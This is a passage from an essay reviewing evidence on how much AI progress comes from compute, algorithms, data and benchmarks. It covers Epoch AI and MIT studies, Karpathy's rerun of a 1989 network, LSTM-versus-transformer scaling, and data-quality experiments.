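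*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also later partly checked for the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. It compared benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with those on which they had not, using only tests from 2024 onwards. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks quite often produced gaps that large, so the difference could be due to chance.

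This is mildly reassuring, but the test would miss preparation that helps equally on publicised and unpublicised benchmarks, as practice with mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions might. The study did not give older models the same practice and retest them, so it doesn't replicate the adjustment.

### What falling prices measure

Prices are easier to find than figures for training compute, because companies have to tell customers what they charge. Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

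The 13-fold figure measures what users pay for a given score and shouldn't be read as the improvement in training methods. Cheaper chips, more efficient software for running models, smaller models and lower profit margins all contribute to it. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up.

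*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models, which many companies can offer, and adjusting for falling hardware prices, the paper attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

Even the remaining factor of 3 does not measure how efficiently developers train models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after equal practice, Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B. The two had taken similar amounts of compute to train, so the compute needed to train a model of that quality had barely changed. Meta had trained a smaller model on more text. Going by the number of parameters, the newer model takes about a ninth as much compute to run.

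Prices also depend on what counts as a unit of work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found from 21,024 listed prices that the quality-adjusted price of AI services roughly halved in a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task rose faster than the price of a token fell.

When Zhu removed benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, which is large for an index that was falling by 0.73 a year. Hardt's defence of benchmarks relies on rankings holding up on new data. Stable rankings are good evidence that a benchmark can be used to tell which of two models is better, but they don't guarantee that it measures the speed of progress correctly.

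### Models trained by reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, whose training included a stage of reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more ordinary training its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed to match it. They fitted a curve of score against training compute for earlier GPT models and used it to find the compute that matched o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100.

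The tenfold figure combines a better method with more compute used in answering, which 6ND leaves out. The reasoning stage probably added less than 20% to the training compute, but the models also do much more computation when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode raised its output another 10 to 20 times. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to longer thinking. The tenfold figure also depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from.

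The results for models up to early 2025 apply only partly to this kind of training. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, compute remained the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but its share fell. GPT-5 fits the earlier pattern even less well. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI focused on expanding the later stages of training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units more capable on the Rosetta Stone scale, which is about a year's progress. A regression on training compute would have predicted a decline, and the whole improvement would have to be attributed to methods.

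There are signs that progress also sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the yearly gain at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in the spring of 2024. However, this was several months before o1 appeared, and the same procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Estimates that include the later stages of training tend to be high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, finds that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Like the 50-fold compute saving for small models on MMLU-Pro, this reflects how little compute developers need to catch up, often by learning from a stronger model's output, rather than how fast the best models improve. In a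 later review for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the overall saving is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Too few companies publish the compute they use for reinforcement learning for a firmer estimate.

A proper decomposition for current models would need separate figures for the compute each model used in learning to predict text, in reinforcement learning, and in answering the test questions. With those figures, a researcher could tell whether GPT-5 did better because OpenAI had found better methods or because it had moved compute from one stage to another.

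Reinforcement learning also makes training data more like benchmarks. It works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and those tasks also make convenient benchmarks. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks they examined, but hardly any better on one for creative writing and one for working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Environments that reward a model for fixing software or solving competition problems may teach generally useful skills, and they also prepare the model for benchmarks with similar tasks.

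The adjustment that worked on the 56 older models would be hard to repeat, because an outside researcher would need a company's private practice tasks, or good substitutes, and permission to train its models on them. The alternative is to test models on work that nobody designed as a benchmark. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its capabilities index. If Epoch AI gives the same tasks to later models, it could compare their improvement at this work with their improvement on the index.

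## Experiments that rerun old methods with new resources

Published records rarely let us separate the effect of a model's method from the effect of its compute, because developers choose the two together. Rerunning a method avoids this problem, as in the chess tests that ran old programs on new computers. The experimenter can train an old design with far more compute than its inventors had, or a recent design with very little.

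Erdil and Besiroglu cite a case from optimisation software in which researchers ran new programs on old computers and old programs on new computers. The computers had become about 20 times faster, while the programs had improved about 9-fold on linear problems and about 50-fold on harder ones in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a logarithmic scale, faster hardware accounted for 58% of the gain on the linear problems and 43% on the harder ones.

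Old and new optimisation programs are easy to compare because both can find the best solution, so the experimenter only has to time them. A neural network gets gradually closer to the right answers, so the experimenter has to choose a score at which to compare the old and new designs.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute popular image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Using public code, they trained each network from scratch until the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They calculated the compute by multiplying the number of passes over the training images by the number of images and the operations per image.

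By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It reached the target after 4 passes over the pictures, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and used about half as many operations on each picture. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown estimated that Moore's law made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

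The saving built up in five steps:

| Network | Saving compared with AlexNet | Saving compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

Small decisions affect these figures. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) fell during training. This often made the newer networks look 2 to 4 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy but hardly affected their own final accuracy.

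Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold is probably an underestimate, because the makers of the later networks had not tuned them to reach AlexNet's score quickly. The figure also leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, because no earlier system had reached that score. They found faster progress in translation. The transformer needed 61 times less compute than a recurrent network from three years earlier to match its performance on the same English-to-French test.

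They also estimated that compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying this by the 25-fold reduction in compute that ShuffleNet had achieved by 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for about 80% of that increase. They call the calculation speculative because it applies a reduction measured on image recognition to experiments that included game-playing programs.

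### Easy and hard targets

The main objection to this method is that the compute saving depends on the target accuracy. VGG-11, a deeper network, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it looks less efficient in this comparison. But VGG-11's final accuracy was higher. If the target were slightly above AlexNet's best score, AlexNet would never reach it, and VGG-11's saving would be infinite.

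The easier the target, the more important compute looks relative to methods. Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to avoid this problem in their ImageNet study. They find that the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold depending on the target.

Hernandez and Brown had worried about this, so they tried a second target of 92.9%, the level of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months, close to the 16 months for the first target. That is reassuring, but two targets are not many, and later networks have far surpassed both. Epoch AI points out that the 16-month figure also lies within Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical estimate of 4 to 25 months, though the range is so wide that this agreement is weak evidence.

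### A 1989 network with modern techniques

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989. Karpathy believed the original pictures no longer existed, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used the same number for training (7,291) and testing (2,007). The original network misread 102 test digits and his copy misread 82. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on his laptop.

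He then added techniques that researchers had developed or made standard since. A different way of scoring errors during training left the result about the same, at 87 mistakes. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, reduced the mistakes to 72, and training on copies of the digits shifted by up to one pixel reduced them to 43. Finally, he added dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, and used a simpler function inside each artificial neuron. These changes reduced the mistakes to 32, about 60% fewer than his first copy made.

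Karpathy also tried about seven times as many training digits, with and without the new techniques:

| Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 82 | 54 |
| Modern techniques | 32 | 24 |

This table has all four combinations, so it allows a proper Shapley decomposition, which attributes 40 of the 58 eliminated mistakes to the techniques and 18 to the data. The two causes overlap here rather than reinforcing each other. More data removes 28 mistakes from the old network but only 8 from the modernised one, probably because the extra digits and several of the techniques all stop the network from memorising its training examples.

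The gain from modern techniques took some additional compute, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as made without any. The modernised network made 80 passes over its training digits instead of 23, about 3.5 times as much training. The old network with more data processed about 30 times as many pictures as before. But Karpathy found that extra passes alone hardly helped the original network, so most of the improvement on the small dataset came from the techniques.

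LeCun's group could have used these techniques in 1989, but discovering them would have been much harder. At three days per run, one workstation could finish about 120 runs in a year. Karpathy's laptop could do the same number in three hours. So finding an improvement may take a lot of compute even when using it takes little.

Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. Vision transformers work very well in large modern systems, but when he built one with about the same size and compute as the 1989 network, it did worse than the old design. He concluded that going much further would have required a bigger network and a more powerful computer.

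### Savings that grow with compute

A method can be worse than its rival in small training runs and much better in large ones. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with ordinary programs whose running times grow at different rates. If one program takes 1,000 steps per item and another takes as many steps per item as there are items, the second is 10 times faster with 100 items but 1,000 times slower with a million.

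Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested language models for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised). They treat compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a given loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). One experiment of any size is enough to measure the gain if f(C) is the same at every scale. But if f(C) rises with C, the new method is a scale-dependent innovation, and the compute it saves can't be summarized in a single number.

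The researchers first ran ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or rival version, adjusted the learning rate, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers entering each layer instead of those leaving it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
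| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU function inside the network instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, gives a total saving of 21.7-fold. But when the researchers compared a complete modern transformer with an LSTM, they measured a saving of only 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, multiplying the separate savings gives 3.55-fold, but the measured saving was 1.33-fold.

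To explain the difference, the researchers imagine putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Ablations, which remove one component at a time, have the same problem, so adding up their published results can greatly exaggerate progress. Hernandez and Brown found an extreme case when they removed batch normalisation, another way of rescaling numbers inside a network, from ShuffleNet. The network failed to learn at all, though they suspected that more careful starting values would have fixed it.

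The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33-fold and 7.9-fold savings come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold. Both are still smaller than the products, but 2.7-fold is not far below 3.55-fold.

### LSTMs, transformers and model size

To see which savings grow with compute, the MIT researchers trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

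loss = 1.9 + A/C^k

where 1.9 is the estimated floor on the loss, and A and k are constants for that design. The exponent k is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's saving grows in proportion to C^0.28, because 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

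The transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a 77-fold saving. The curve for a transformer with 2017-style components has an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern version, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

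The other scale-dependent innovation in the paper is a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues' later work on Chinchilla showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the MIT researchers' figure for a 2023 budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens for the same budget. Developers who follow it can match the loss of the Kaplan-style model with 3.7 times less compute.

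This saving comes from a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, though the MIT researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what rule the developers of many models used. The calculation also relies on the scaling law's original constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the saving falls to about 2.4-fold.

### Adding up the savings

At the 2023 budget, switching from LSTMs to transformers saves an estimated 352-fold, and rebalancing size and data saves 3.7-fold. Innovations that the researchers treat as equally useful at every scale add another 2.6-fold. This includes a 2-fold saving for mixture-of-experts models, which they took from other studies. Together these give

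352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or 3,360 by the researchers' own figures. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of this total, and the transformer and rebalancing together for 88%. The statistical estimate for the same period is 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Cleaner data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many minor improvements may account for some of it.

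The same methods save far less in small training runs. With 10^16 FLOP, the researchers estimate that progress in methods might amount to only 20-fold. Combining their figures with Ho and colleagues' estimate of the growth in compute gives a rough division of progress in language models:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute, 2014–2023 | 17 million | 67% |
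| Better methods, as measured in small training runs | 20 | 12% |
| Extra savings from the same methods in large training runs | about 170 | 21% |

The gain in the last row requires both the methods and the compute, like the 25 joint points in the invented example. An ordinary regression on compute and date tends to attribute this gain to methods because it arrived over time. But if developers had discovered the transformer and never increased their compute, they would have missed most of the gain.

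Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the paper's first version. In that version, methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the compute developers actually used, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of the smaller gain came from the transformer. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months by the first measure and every 13 months by the second.

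### How far to trust the total

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation to the 2023 budget, which is more than 10,000 times what the largest of these experiments used, so a small error in the exponents has a large effect. When the researchers made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical estimate of 22,000-fold lies inside that range, so there may be no unexplained factor, or there may be one as large as 45. The two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the total in every version of this test.

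Kaplan's rule shows the risk of this kind of extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to their results, and their rule was wrong partly because the models they used were too small.

Tuning is another problem, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers but have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. The MIT researchers acknowledge that better settings could improve the LSTM's exponent, which would shrink the transformer's advantage in large training runs.

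Hindsight may have made the old method look too good in other ways. The LSTM in these experiments uses an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule introduced after 2012. The MIT researchers also abandoned the dropout settings that experts recommended in 2017, and this lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. A network trained exactly as in 2012 would probably have done worse, so the measured progress would have been larger. This could explain part of the missing factor of 6.5. Hernandez and Brown believed their version of AlexNet had a similar advantage because it used better starting values than the original.

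The saving from mixture-of-experts models may also be larger than 2-fold. Forethought cites two papers in which the saving grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total to about 12,000-fold and give scale-dependent innovations an even larger share.

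MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* summarises the first version of the paper, which credited the transformer and rebalancing with 91% of the gains at the compute of the largest 2025 models. The revised paper stops at 2023 and gives 88%. The main result is the same in both versions, that a few innovations account for most of the saving and depend on large amounts of compute.

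### Progress depends on the baseline

Scale-dependent innovations also make it difficult to say how fast methods are improving. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the model's efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

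The company invents nothing in either case. Its advantage over the LSTM grows only because its compute grows and LSTMs make poorer use of extra compute. Both growth rates are correct, but only the comparison with the ordinary transformer shows whether the company's methods are improving.

A smooth historical trend may therefore come from a single invention followed by years of growing budgets. Someone who credits benchmarks with each year's apparent improvement in methods may be counting one discovery many times.

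### Whether researchers were aiming at large scale

One explanation for these results is that good methods naturally need a lot of compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress mostly favoured large training runs, but suggest this may have happened because compute was growing. Researchers who expect bigger computers look for methods that will use them well. Economists call this tendency to invent what circumstances reward directed technical change.

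Cunningham and colleagues describe what is at stake with two simple formulas. In the usual one, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles capability. In an extreme alternative,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing until compute grows too. If the alternative were a law of nature, freezing compute would eventually stop progress. But if it only describes what researchers chose to work on, they could respond to a freeze by looking for methods that suit small training runs.

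The history of image recognition gives this reply some support. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which held the efficiency record for part of the period that Hernandez and Brown studied, were designed for mobile devices, where small networks are useful. They raised the saving over AlexNet from 4.3-fold to 25-fold. Karpathy's rerun also supports the argument, because dropout and modern optimisers worked well on a network with 10,000 parameters, though hardly anyone had developed them for networks that small.

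On the other hand, he quickly ran out of easy improvements, which suggests that small networks have limits, though he tried only briefly. For language models, the 12% in the table is best read as what researchers found for small training runs while most of them were aiming at large ones. If compute had stopped growing, they would probably have found more, but rerunning existing methods can't show how much more.

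### A few decisive choices or many small gains

Shared tests seem most necessary for small improvements. Switching to the SwiGLU function reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, which according to the fitted curve lowers a loss of 5.3 by only about 0.05. Nobody would notice that by reading the model's output, so researchers need precise measurement to know the change is worth keeping. The four changes to the transformer since 2017 together reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 to 2.7. In language models, the improvements that depend most on careful measurement therefore seem to have contributed least to the total, although some of them also make training more reliable, which these factors don't measure.

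A company can also make such measurements privately, by holding back some text from training and calculating a model's loss on it. Hoffmann and colleagues found the better balance between model size and data by comparing losses, without a public leaderboard.

In image recognition, the 44-fold saving in compute came in five steps of between 1.2-fold and 4.3-fold, and researchers could compare all the networks involved on ImageNet. If benchmarks help mainly by letting a field collect moderate improvements, image recognition is a better example than language models. But Hernandez and Brown measured the steps at only one level of accuracy, and nobody has checked how much each would save across a wide range of compute.

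For language models, the case for benchmarks depends heavily on the transformer. Its early results included a large improvement on a shared translation test, which made its advantage easy to see. The advantage was also large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who still used LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about four more years of growth to make up for a 352-fold disadvantage.

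The benchmark contributed four years of progress only if researchers would otherwise have ignored the transformer until 2023. That is unlikely, because the transformer's advantage becomes more obvious as compute grows. Forethought argues that in 2026 even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, so researchers would almost certainly notice. A gap that large shows up on almost any test, including a company's private one.

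Benchmarks can also delay a scale-dependent method if researchers test it with too little compute. On the 1989 digits, the miniature vision transformer would have scored worse than the old design, so anyone choosing by score would have rejected it. But the language transformer was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest experiments. A shared test in 2017 would therefore have led researchers to the right design, and without one they would probably have chosen it later. Once they switched, they would have gained most of the accumulated efficiency gain at once, and the lasting loss would have been the work on transformers that nobody had done in the meantime.

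## Experiments that change only the training data

The MIT comparison of LSTMs with transformers used the same training text for every model, so it could not measure the effect of better text. The contribution of data is harder to test than a network design because training on more data usually takes more computation.

### When more data is also more compute

By the formula C = 6ND, doubling the training tokens while keeping the model the same size also doubles the compute. The model with 1 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.53 with 20 billion tokens and about 2.45 with 40 billion. One analysis could credit this improvement of 0.08 to data and another could credit it to compute, so adding their figures would count it twice.

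Suppose instead that the developer doubles the tokens but keeps compute fixed. The model must then shrink to 500 million parameters, and the predicted loss rises slightly, to 2.55. When model size and data are already balanced, extra tokens bring almost no benefit without extra compute to process them.

But the formula assumes that the text is new. A developer who has only 20 billion different tokens can double D only by repeating them, and repeating text many times improves a model less than adding new text does. The amount of available data therefore mainly limits how much compute a developer can use well.

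The quality of training data is easier to isolate than its quantity. Two collections of text can have the same number of tokens, and so take the same compute to train on, but produce models of very different ability. An experimenter can swap one for the other and keep everything else the same.

### Quantity before the experiments

Researchers were enthusiastic about large datasets long before anyone ran such tests. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) announced an article in which he, Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig urged researchers to give up elegant theories and "make use of the best ally we have", meaning data. Davis Marques summarizes the article's claim as a general rule that simple models with a lot of data beat complex models with less. On this view, speech recognition and translation had succeeded because many examples already existed "in the wild".

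This argument is close to Sutton's bitter lesson, with data in place of computation. It also suggests that benchmarks were not essential as a source of data, since people translate documents whether or not anyone runs a contest. But it rests on success stories in which data and computing power grew together. In speech recognition, DARPA's tests also supplied some of the recordings.

### Training on 300 million pictures

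Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the idea in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They used JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

The researchers trained the same 101-layer network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and on the full collection of 300 million. They then adapted each network to find objects in pictures from the COCO benchmark. Each tenfold increase in the number of training pictures added about the same number of points to the score. The network scored 31.9 out of 100 with 30 million pictures and 36.8 with 300 million.

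Each network made four passes over its pictures, so ten times the pictures also meant ten times the compute. Other results in the paper can be used to roughly separate the two effects. The network trained on the full collection scored 35.0 after 1.3 passes, which is about as much training as four passes over 100 million pictures. According to the logarithmic curve, the network with 100 million pictures should score about 34.5. Tripling the number of different pictures therefore added about half a point at equal compute, and continuing to four passes added another 1.8 points.

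By this estimate, most of the gain from 100 million to 300 million pictures needed extra compute. It may also have needed the extra pictures, since a network learns less from pictures it has already seen. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a network with twelve passes over 100 million pictures. The gain also depended on network size, as replacing ImageNet with the 300 million pictures added 3 points for a 152-layer network but only 1.9 for a 50-layer one.

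Training on more pictures didn't always produce a higher score. A network that made 150 passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures scored 34.5, while one trained on 30 million JFT pictures scored 31.9. The ImageNet network did about one and a half times as much training, but on only one twenty-fifth as many different pictures. ImageNet's more reliable labels may explain its higher score. But the training settings were also better for ImageNet, because researchers had been tuning them for years. Sun and colleagues think their results therefore underestimate the value of large datasets.

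### ImageNet as a test and as training data

The standard ImageNet contest data contains 1.2 million pictures for training and 50,000 for validation, which researchers use as a test. An analyst could reasonably count the training pictures either as data or as part of the benchmark's contribution, but not as both if the shares are to add up.

The share of progress attributed to data also depends on the starting date. Erdil and Besiroglu's decomposition attributes none of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to data, because both networks were trained on ImageNet. If the comparison began with a network from before 2009, it could attribute a large share to ImageNet.

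JFT, by contrast, provided training data without a public contest. Google built it from the data behind its image search, so at least one company could collect a huge number of pictures without a benchmark. But outsiders couldn't use JFT as they used ImageNet, and Google's researchers still relied on public benchmarks to test whether training on JFT helped.

ImageNet also remained useful alongside the much larger JFT collection. On COCO's official test, a network trained on JFT alone scored 36.7, and one trained first on ImageNet and then on JFT scored 37.4.

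A benchmark with a fixed training set makes it easy to compare methods, but it can also give researchers little reason to collect more data. Sun and colleagues point out that computing power and network size had grown enormously since 2012, yet researchers were still training on ImageNet's roughly one million pictures. The ImageNet benchmark supplied the data for AlexNet, but it may have slowed the growth of training data afterwards. It was probably not the only cause, since Sun and colleagues mainly blame the lack of larger collections that people had checked.

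### A contest to choose the data

DataComp-LM, a benchmark for language models introduced in 2024, fixes the training procedure and the compute, and participants compete by choosing the data. They start from 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and can remove duplicates, filter out low-quality pages or change the mixture of sources. The benchmark then tests the resulting models on 53 tasks.

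According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the organisers' own dataset needs about 10 times less compute than older data for the same performance. But in their comparison, most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in the compute they needed, at between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. So moving from one widely used web dataset to another had usually brought a modest gain, smaller than the gain from a systematic search.

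Here a benchmark helped to produce better data as well as measure it. The result is stronger evidence for the value of controlled comparisons than for that of open competition, because the organisers made the winning dataset themselves. A company could run the same comparisons in private, and Meta chose part of the data for Llama 3 in a similar way.

Researchers need outside tests more for comparing training data than for comparing network designs. They can compare two designs by training both on the same text and seeing which has the lower loss. This doesn't work for two collections of text, because some text is easier to predict and each model has an advantage on text like its own training data. Researchers therefore have to compare the models on some other task, usually a benchmark. So the conclusion that careful measurement seemed to play a small role in language models' progress applies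 to network design and may not apply to data.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the test largely determines what counts as good data. He defines high-quality data as data aligned with the tasks people want models to do, or "cynically: the evals". He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later Chinese model. He says that their designs and training methods are practically identical, and that Qwen3 performs far better almost entirely because it has more data, and that data is better targeted. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

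Millidge was writing from experience and offered no measurements. He proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, with compute fixed, and bet that most of the gain would come from the data.

### Old and new recipes, old and new text

A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They used seven publicly known training recipes and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network design, the optimiser and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered version of a far larger web crawl.

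They trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best balance of model size and data at each. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each new recipe or dataset, they calculated how much less compute it needed to match the older one's score.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in compute | Saving per year |
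|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The 12-fold saving mostly reflects the quality of the data. At 10^19 FLOP, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 290 million parameters trained on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so none of the models needed to repeat much text. A much larger model would run out of OpenWebText almost immediately, and the size of the newer collections would then also matter.

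Patel and Han say the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. Across their 49 combinations of the two, a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings overlap considerably. If they were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, and the measured joint saving is only about 15-fold. The MIT researchers found the same kind of overlap when they combined changes to the transformer.

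Because the savings overlap, data's share of the joint saving depends on whether it is counted first or second. On a logarithmic scale, its share is more than half either way, at 92% if counted first and 52% if counted second, assuming that both separate figures have the same starting point. A Shapley decomposition, which averages the two orders, gives 72%.

### What the small models leave out

The largest of these runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful filtering. Patel and Han suspect that large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times works worse than using a larger, less filtered collection.

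Small runs also understate the recipes' value. Many changes to network design keep large training runs from failing or let them fit on the available chips. These changes let developers use more compute, but they may not save any in a small run. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate but few other settings, which adds uncertainty to the recipes' scores.

The choice of tests probably helped some datasets more than others. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. UltraFineWeb's pages were filtered with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance. Some of the 12-fold saving may therefore come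 from a closer match between the text and the tests, as with the training on test tasks that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied.

One reader objected that the comparison should have used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (its logarithm is the loss). Using perplexity would have avoided multiple-choice questions, but someone would still have had to choose the text for the models to predict.

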